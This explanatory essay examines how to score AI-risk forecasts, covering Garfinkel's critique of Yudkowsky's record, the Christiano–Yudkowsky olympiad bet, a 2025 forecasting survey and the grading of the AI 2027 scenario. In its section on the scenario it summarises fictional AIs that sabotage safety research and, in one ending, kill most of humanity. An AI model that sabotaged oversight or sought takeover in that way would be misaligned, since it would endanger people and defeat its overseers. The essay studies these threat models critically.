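Panels and coherence checks start from stated probabilities, but many well-known people in the AI debate have made most of their predictions in words, so their admirers and critics argue from memory about how good those predictions were. They argue most about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone to develop the case that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) could kill everyone. By 2022 he was saying publicly that it almost certainly would.

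### Garfinkel's case against deference

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimate of AI risk no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, mostly leaves the arguments about AI aside. He claims that Yudkowsky's record of forecasting technology is "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tends to state dramatic views too confidently. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-middle single-digit percentage, a risk he called extremely high.

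He gives six examples and considers two of them fairly clear-cut. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected people to misuse it and destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. His institute began designing a programming language for the purpose.

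The third example comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement that has a few deep insights and writes an AI able to improve its own code, which then becomes immensely powerful without much computing power. Hanson thought that computing power and data mattered more. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's view fits the following decade better, because AI progress has depended on huge amounts of both.

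The fourth and fifth examples concern arguments. Yudkowsky recalls giving a roughly 50% chance of doom in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the case for doom still had large gaps then. In 2016 Yudkowsky put great weight on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about consistent preferences to draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave. Critics later argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about that behavior. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky has never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

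Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a full review would give a better impression. He thought a one-sided list was fair because many readers already admired Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes. He gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post.

### What his critics replied

Some critics objected to using the opinions of a 20-year-old, especially since Yudkowsky had disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel answered that the belief about nanotechnology closely resembled Yudkowsky's current belief about AI. In both cases Yudkowsky was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and he had helped found an institute because of his belief about nanotechnology.

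Others complained that Yudkowsky's successes had been left out. Long before most people took the idea seriously, he argued that advanced AI would matter, and many researchers later moved towards his view. He also says that he came out of the 2008 debate better than Hanson did. Hanson had expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this as less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, and Garfinkel agrees that this now looks like a dead end.

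The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected more generally, replying to Garfinkel that opening up a new field is very different from forecasting next year's events. He argued that anyone who opens up a new field will have a mixed record, and that people with no embarrassing misses have usually made no bold claims. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker but said this was no reason to give his probabilities extra weight.

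Ngo doubted that the exact probabilities mattered much. He imagined a project whose value depends on a few claims that Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo thinks 10% likely. If we halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and then give it 30% of the weight, we get

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

which is only about twice Ngo's own figure. He thought a factor of two would seldom change a decision about funding research in such an uncertain field.

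Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied with a case in which the probability matters a great deal. Preventing a pandemic that would end humanity does lasting good only if AI doesn't end humanity anyway. Someone who gives AI a 50% chance of doing so should therefore halve their estimate of that work's value, while someone who gives it 99.99%, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should divide theirs by 10,000. Ngo answered that people should split their resources between rival views of the world instead of averaging the probabilities. But they would still have to decide how much to give each view, and Garfinkel's argument applies directly to that decision.

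### Why nobody can score this record

We can't calculate calibration error or resolution for Yudkowsky's early record because it lacks a probability for each forecast, a complete list of the forecasts and an agreed outcome for each.

Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. If he meant a 60% chance, his Brier score for the miss is 0.36 and his log score is ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92. If he meant 95%, the scores are 0.90 and −3.00. The essay does mention a "virtual certainty", but that was about people misusing nanotechnology once they had it. Nobody can score that claim because nanotechnology never arrived.

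The missing list is a bigger problem. Here are two invented forecasting records:

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 80% | 20, of which 16 happen | 6, of which 2 happen |
| Forecasts of 20% | 20, of which 4 happen | 6, of which 2 happen |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.118 |
| Resolution | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and can tell likely events from unlikely ones, while the second is badly overconfident and can't. Yet a critic could cite four confident failures from either record, and a defender could cite two confident successes from either. We can't tell which forecaster is which from remembered hits and misses, because the two differ in how many other forecasts they made and how those turned out.

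Only the first two of Garfinkel's examples have clear outcomes. The basement scenario looks much less likely than it did in 2008, but nobody has built a superintelligent AI in any other way. The examples about weak arguments count against Yudkowsky only if the reader agrees that the arguments were weak, and most people who agree with him about AI don't think they were.

Both sides have also been tempted to change the standard of evidence. Shortly before Garfinkel's post, the blogger Jotto had criticised Yudkowsky for claiming a good forecasting record without any scored probabilities. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, then complained that Jotto was happy to share Garfinkel's list of failures, which had no scored probabilities either. Jotto answered that neither was a real track record, but that if someone claims to have predicted things well, it is fair to point out what they got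 wrong. That seems reasonable, as long as people treat the successes the same way. Bensinger also guessed that even a hundred scored forecasts about AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about advanced AI.

### What a list of misses can support

A list of misses is still some evidence of overconfidence, but its strength depends on how many predictions the critic had to choose from. In an invented example, two people make bold predictions and assign each prediction a probability of 80%. The first is well calibrated and is right 80% of the time, while the second is overconfident and is right only 40% of the time. A critic searches the writings of one of them and finds at least two clear misses.

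If that person made five bold predictions, the chance of finding two or more misses was 26% if they were well calibrated and 91% if they were overconfident. The likelihood ratio is 3.5 in favour of overconfidence. If they made 20 bold predictions, the chances are 93% and almost 100%, and the ratio falls to 1.07, because nearly everyone who makes that many will have at least two misses.

Yudkowsky has published a great deal since the 1990s, so searching everything he wrote would be closer to the second case. But Garfinkel didn't need to search hard for his two clearest examples. Fear of nanotechnology was, by his account, a large part of why the institute was founded, and Yudkowsky spent years on the plan to build an AI. Few people make more than a handful of predictions this central to their lives, so these misses are more informative. A reader could fairly conclude that Yudkowsky was overconfident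 about technology around 2000, and suspect that he still is.

That suspicion isn't enough to determine what his estimate of AI risk should be. If we had a long record of his 99% forecasts, we could replace 99% with the share that came true, but no such record exists. Halving the number, as Ngo did for the sake of argument, would still leave a risk of about 50%, roughly ten times Garfinkel's estimate. The two clearest misses are mostly about how soon a technology would arrive, so they are weaker evidence on whether a superintelligent AI, once built, would be deadly.

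### Gradual or abrupt takeoff

Yudkowsky also stated probabilities in a test against Paul Christiano, another leading researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The test grew out of a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a 2021 discussion about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the two disagreed more about what would happen before a superintelligent AI existed than about what it would do.

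Christiano expects gradual change, in which many people will have AIs that earn a lot of money and speed up economic growth before anyone has a slightly better one that can transform the world. He wouldn't be surprised if an industry that spends $1 billion a year on research suddenly went from no profit to $1 billion a year, but he would be astonished if it suddenly earned $100 billion, and even more so if someone took over the world after spending $100 million.

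Yudkowsky expects life to look fairly normal until AI abruptly becomes powerful enough to end it. He argues that human and chimpanzee brains have mostly the same design, but chimpanzees have no science at all, so a small improvement in an AI's design might also make an enormous difference. The dispute matters for safety because a gradual takeoff would give people more time to learn from the failures of weaker systems.

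Even so, the two men struggled to find a question they would answer differently. Both would extrapolate a steady trend for the next few years, since Yudkowsky expects it to continue until shortly before the end of the world. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including AI profits, spending on computing power and how often trends break. Yudkowsky said he didn't follow such figures closely and cared more about what AI systems could do. Christiano answered that if their near-term forecasts really were the same, Yudkowsky couldn't claim later that events had proved him right.

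Yudkowsky did name some events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including average programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, and he thought people would have to face the dangers of AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world was too close to ending for four more years of growth, when the winnings would be of little use.

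Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views partly overlapped. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If Yudkowsky gave it a hypothetical 90%, a fast takeoff would yield a likelihood ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 2.7 in his favour.

### The olympiad question

They eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Contestants write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, with four and a half hours on each of two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under these time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI could solve the hardest problem of the year, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that. The stake was reputation, which Christiano measured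 in bits of "epistemic credit".

Christiano later listed his conditions for conceding in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist before 15 July 2025, work within the contest's time limits and solve enough problems without partial credit. A company could grade its own system's proofs if the marks looked defensible, but it couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. Christiano also noted a disagreement about the deadline, because Yudkowsky had written at one point about the capability existing by the end of 2025, which would have allowed attempts after the contest. Christiano would have given that version a probability of about 10%.

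In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the organisers had certified Google's result, and that OpenAI hadn't entered officially but had tested its model on the same problems. OpenAI said that three former medallists had graded each proof, in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. Both systems solved the first five problems and earned 35 of the 42 points, the minimum for gold.

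The market could settle as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A later comment under Christiano's post says that it did settle that way, "with Paul confirming". The results came in July, so the argument about the deadline no longer mattered. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the outcome wasn't entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem, and neither system solved problem 6. This is good evidence that Christiano understood the difficulty of the problems fairly well. But both men had given probabilities only for the gold medal, and on that question Yudkowsky did better.

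### One bit of evidence

After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano decided to treat his forecast as exactly 16%. The scores are then as follows, with lower Brier scores and higher log scores better:

| | Yudkowsky (16%) | Christiano (8%) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, given the gold medal | 0.84² ≈ 0.71 | 0.92² ≈ 0.85 | |
| Log score, given the gold medal | −1.83 | −2.53 | 0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2 for Yudkowsky |
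| Brier score if there had been no medal | 0.16² ≈ 0.026 | 0.08² ≈ 0.006 | |
| Log score if there had been no medal | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.92 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.1 for Christiano |

A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, because the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. A reader who thought the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If Yudkowsky's "at least 16%" meant 30%, the ratio would be 3.75, but he can't claim the higher figure now because he didn't state it at the time. The year before, Google's systems had earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, though they took longer than the contest allows. Yudkowsky had made no forecast about a silver medal, and Christiano had said in advance that he would get no credit for one without a forecast.

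Both forecasts scored worse than an uninformed guess of 50%, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25, though Yudkowsky's was less wrong. Christiano's 8% was close to the 8.6% that AI experts gave in the extinction tournament. A record of one settled question is one-sided, so the whole Brier score counts as calibration error, but that doesn't mean either man is badly calibrated. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8% chance should happen about one time in 12.

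The question was never likely to separate them by much. If Christiano's 8% was right, each independent question of this kind would add an average of

0.92 × ln(0.92 ÷ 0.84) + 0.08 × ln(0.08 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 0.028

to his lead in total log score. He would need about 106 of them to reach a likelihood ratio of 20. If 16% was right, Yudkowsky would need about 87. They had managed to agree on one.

Even the ratio of 2 compares two numbers that the men produced in a hurry. Christiano first suggested that an observer who gave them equal weight should, after a gold medal, give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought 1.05 times was more sensible. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really want to know whose picture of AI is right.

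Suppose we think there is only a one-in-five chance that the 8% and 16% reflect their pictures of AI. Otherwise, both pictures imply the same 12%. The gold medal then had a probability of

0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 12.8%

on Yudkowsky's picture and 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 11.2% on Christiano's. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.14. The comment on the market page gives a reason to make some such discount. Christiano's first reaction had been that gold by 2025 was out of the question, and he raised his estimate within a week by looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. He concluded that this part of his error was "not really about AI forecasting".

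### Did it test abruptness or only speed?

In February 2022 Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. His probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. The chance of a hard takeoff might rise because a medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning does.

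We can work out the likelihood ratios these numbers imply. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so he thought a medal twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. Going from 30% to 50% moves the odds from 3:7 to 1:1, a ratio of about 2.3. Since his overall forecast was 8%, he must have given a medal a chance of roughly 13% if takeoff would be abrupt and 6% if it would be gradual:

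0.3 × 13.3% + 0.7 × 5.7% ≈ 8%

By Christiano's account, then, the question tested abruptness as well as speed. But he added that the change in his views should be smaller if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, as later happened. He also said the question couldn't show whether trends are reliable, because there was almost no earlier trend in olympiad results. Nor could it show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, where his theory most clearly predicts smooth progress, because few people had worked on proving theorems by computer. He and Yudkowsky also favoured similar methods for the task.

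The results came in steps, with Google's score rising from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025. Christiano wrote before the 2025 contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, which means he was surprised by its speed. Testing whether progress was abrupt would require measuring the jumps from one year to the next, because a question with a single deadline resolves the same way whether progress is steady or sudden.

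Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were weak evidence even about capabilities. The olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates their difficulty on a scale where the hardest score around 50. In 2025 he rated the first five problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth at 50. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than problems AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, because the systems proved all five in a single submission without a logical gap.

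Luck therefore had a lot to do with the medal. With a more typical second hard problem, the same systems might have solved only four problems and missed gold. Christiano had allowed for the chance of an easy year in his 8%.

But Epoch AI was asking what the contest added to what people knew in June 2025, while the bet compares forecasts made more than three years earlier. Much of the progress that made the medal unsurprising by June 2025 would have surprised Christiano in 2022. Mowshowitz also thought the method mattered more than the medal, because both companies said they had used general-purpose language models without outside tools, and traders on prediction markets had considered gold unlikely that year. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had forecast the method, so it doesn't affect the bet's score.

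### What the bet leaves out

Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom depends both on fast or abrupt progress and on alignment being so difficult that people fail at it. An AI can write the same olympiad proofs whether alignment is easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio those proofs provide between hard and easy alignment is about 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if takeoff is abrupt and 20% if it is gradual. Raising the chance of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, the most that Christiano had suggested, would raise the reader's overall risk from

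0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

to 50%. The olympiad would have changed only the weights. The 80% and the 20%, which express how hard the reader thinks alignment is in each case, would be exactly as uncertain as before, and Garfinkel's list of old predictions about nanotechnology and programming languages doesn't test them either.

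## The 2025 AI forecasting survey and AI 2027: scoring a view of the near future

The olympiad bet compared Christiano and Yudkowsky on one event, whereas several hundred people forecast a whole year of AI progress in a survey that the website AI Digest ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey. Dean and Lifland also helped to write AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kill nearly everyone in 2030. About half of the survey's questions concerned tests of skills that matter for AI research, so it tracked the early steps of that threat model.

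Most of the 421 respondents had heard of the survey through X and newsletters. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction above 10%. Most were therefore far more worried than the superforecasters in the extinction tournament.

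### What they expected of 2025

| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems, where 1 matches an expert's solution | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
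| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, except on Cybench, where the outcome was 20 percentage points higher than forecast. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Respondents also started from too low a figure, because the survey gave 35% as the best score so far when a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model.

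The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median from after it was about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups gave a forecast of 40%, which was closer to the actual result than either group's median.

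Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on an old number for OpenAI, and Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the corrected figure. So people who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They also expected the public to worry about technology much more than it did.

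Respondents could add an 80% interval, meaning a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The share of ranges that did contain it was 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Over all seven questions, it comes to

702 ÷ 906 ≈ 77%

which looks like excellent calibration. But there were only seven outcomes, and another surprise as large as the one about revenue would have lowered the figure for everyone.

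### Short timelines, long timelines and equal accuracy

Epoch AI compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. On a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second 0.059. The p-value was 0.39, so a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the groups were equally accurate. That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.085 and a 95% range for the true gap of

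0.073 ± 0.167, or −0.09 to 0.24

in favour of longer timelines. A large average difference is therefore unlikely, at least on these five benchmarks.

People with shorter timelines did tend to expect higher benchmark scores, though. If one group had forecast 46% for FrontierMath and the other 35% (invented numbers), their errors would have been almost equal, because the actual score was 40.7%. If the score had been 50%, the first group would have been much closer. The p-value accounts for variation between respondents, but not for the other results 2025 could have produced.

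Staff at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, did well. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of 413 people on the leaderboard, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, 41st. Kokotajlo came 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. These ranks cover only staff who agreed to share their names, and Lifland, who resolved the questions, kept his own rank private. All three named forecasters overestimated progress on at least one benchmark. They did especially well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast.

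The forecasters were about right on benchmarks, but this doesn't by itself show that human-level AI is on track for 2030, their median date. AI Futures Project notes that one might "naively" draw that conclusion. Epoch AI explains that someone can have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, or because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. It says a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, is how well they think benchmarks measure this progress. Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence was then around 2031, while Erdil has argued that it is several decades away.

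An invented example shows how little a benchmark can do to settle such a dispute. Anna and Ben both give a 70% chance that AI will pass some hard programming test next year. If it does, Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be doing most AI research within five years, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. If it doesn't, both think this won't happen. Their forecasts for the automation of research are

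Anna: 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%

Ben: 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%

When AI passes the test, Anna's forecast rises to 60% and Ben's to 5%. Both rose by the same factor, so Anna's is still 12 times Ben's. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 because they gave the same probability to AI passing the test.

### Three questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels of risk by the end of 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, then rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas:

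| Area | Change asked about | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | not settled | |

The Brier score for the three settled questions is

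(0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. As in any one-sided record, the whole 0.26 counts as calibration error.

That doesn't mean the forecasters were badly calibrated. If 60%, 30% and 65% had been the true probabilities, the expected Brier score would have been

(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.23

so the actual score was only a little worse than a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect.

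Most of the error comes from the question about weapons, and for a while it was unclear whether that question would count. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025, dropping persuasion and replacing the weapons category with one for biological and chemical capabilities. In May, Binksmith and colleagues said they would not be able to settle either question. Epoch AI's final table counts the weapons question as a yes. That ruling about a definition nearly doubled the measured error, which would otherwise have been (0.16 + 0.1225) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.14.

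The question also asked what OpenAI would report, which can differ from the actual danger. The classification depends on what the model can do, which tests the company runs, where it sets the threshold and how cautious it is when the tests are inconclusive. Several respondents expected companies to understate the risk, but OpenAI may have tended to overstate it. In a comment to the AI Futures Project, one reader pointed out that OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach the high level in biology, while Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger protection. The reader added that the underlying studies concerned help for novices, and that there was much less evidence about laboratory work or help for experts.

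Suppose OpenAI would announce a high level 95% of the time if its models gave novices real help with weapons, and 50% of the time, as a precaution, if they didn't. With these invented numbers, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 in favour of real help, which would move a reader from even odds to about 66%. A forecaster who correctly predicted the announcement would therefore have shown only modest insight into the danger.

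Forecasters do seem to have misjudged the risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model was high risk if it could either help an expert to develop a new kind of threat or help someone with basic training to create a known one. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they overlooked the second, which Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 achieved.

### Why anyone writes a scenario

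Unlike the survey, which asked for separate numbers, AI 2027 tells a single story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates most of its programming in early 2027, and China steals its leading model. OpenBrain's AIs then improve one another, and by the end of the year they far exceed the best humans at every mental task. Employees find signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design and humans survive.

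In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland gave several reasons for writing the forecast as a story. People often mention an AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and a concrete story gives others something to disagree with. It also reaches readers who would never finish an abstract argument. The authors also learned from trying to write a happy ending that would still work if two or three months weren't enough to make AI safe. They tried for some time and failed, because they couldn't find believable political events that would allow more time.

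Lifland acknowledged that a vague story is more likely to come true than a detailed one. He and his co-authors aimed to get the main features right, then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For example, they had to give the AIs particular goals, which he recalled thinking had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being correct. By that estimate, the complete story can't be more likely than 10% or 20%.

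Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem. If some dramatic event has a 3% chance each month, as in an example of Lifland's, the likeliest forecast for any one month is that nothing dramatic happens. Over three years, however, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

so a story without any would be unrealistically calm. A writer who includes one has to choose what it is and when it happens, and will almost certainly choose wrongly.

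With enough details, even an excellent forecaster will get something wrong. An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. If each had a 90% chance of coming true and they were independent, about 48 would be right on average, but the chance that all 53 were right would be only

0.9⁵³ ≈ 0.4%

Real predictions tend to come true or fail together, which raises this figure, but not by enough to make a perfect record likely. One false detail or one striking success is therefore almost no evidence of the forecast's quality.

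In 2026 the tracker's maker rated 14 of the predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes gives a rate of 27 ÷ 53 ≈ 51%, or 27 ÷ 31 ≈ 87% if the emerging and untestable predictions are left out. Neither figure measures calibration, since the predictions had no probabilities attached, and "on track" is itself a forecast. The maker also says that one aim of the project is to create urgency about safety. Predictions about security risks and government involvement have tended to come true early, while many of those about raw capabilities are late.

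### Grading the pace

The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 forecast differently. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the method: write a detailed story, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and, if so, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story. The project then speeds up or slows down its forecast for the rest. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

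Some of the individual comparisons for 2025 were:

| Measure | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The AI 2027 team put overall progress at about 65% of the pace they had predicted and judged most of the unquantified claims to be on schedule. They acknowledged that some of those claims had been easy. For example, a passage about how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it. Such a passage can't show that their forecast was better than a rival's, because the rival would have given it the same probability.

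The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors cared more about what AI could do with that power, so they averaged within each category first and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and the median prediction scores 84%.

The pace of progress on a single measure can differ depending on which forecast curve it is compared with. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of programming tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. This length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model behind AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error.

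AI 2027 scored worst on "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, which its predicted explosion of progress depends on. Its forecasters graded uplift at 17%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, they explained that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. In comments on their own blog, the AI Futures Project, they linked the original mistake to a METR trial, published only after AI 2027, in which open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools. To see how the revision affects the grade, suppose, with invented numbers, that they had expected the speed-up to grow from 1.3 to 1.5 times over the year, and now think it grew from 1.1 to 1.3 times. It grew by the predicted 0.2, but comparing the final 1.3 with the original starting point of 1.3 shows no progress.

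In a later update in 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. But the project had also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which progress had been slow, so part of the rise may come from their removal. Its biggest error was on public concern about AI, which hadn't grown in the survey it used. It also found no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026.

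### Why a pace is not a score

A pace can be turned into new dates. The story began in April 2025, reached its takeoff about 21 months later and finished it after about 33. At 65% of the pace, these become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

which matches the authors' "late-2027 to mid-2029". After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

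But we can't judge a pace of 65% without knowing what the forecaster expected. An AI 2027 author, commenting on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, said the scenario had been roughly his "80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", which means he thought there was about an 80% chance that progress would be slower than in the scenario.

Imagine two people who publish the same scenario but privately hold different views about its pace:

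| Pace | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 70% | 20% |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Below 0.5 | 5% | 30% |

When the pace turns out to be 0.65, both get the same grade, but their log scores would differ because the second gave this outcome twice the probability that the first did.

A pace also doesn't show how a forecast compares with its rivals. If a sceptic had published a scenario in which everything happened half as fast as in AI 2027, actual events would be moving at 0.65 ÷ 0.5 = 1.3 times the sceptic's pace. AI 2027 would be too fast by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5 and the sceptic's scenario too slow by a factor of 1.3, so the sceptic's scenario would be slightly more accurate.

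More seriously, the method can push back the story's dates but can hardly refute the story itself. At a pace of 0.3, the takeoff would begin in early 2031 and otherwise happen as written. Only the third step, checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction", could count against the story, and the authors haven't stated what would qualify. The method is useful to someone who already accepts the story and wants to know when it will happen, but a doubter would need a test that the story could fail.

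### The experts' forecasts for 2026

LEAP, the monthly expert panel, avoids some of these problems because its questions specify quantities and dates. Late in 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

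The surprise was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems in total. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a little luck can turn a small improvement into a large jump in the score. The surprise still adds to the pattern from the extinction tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had both expected too little progress on benchmarks.

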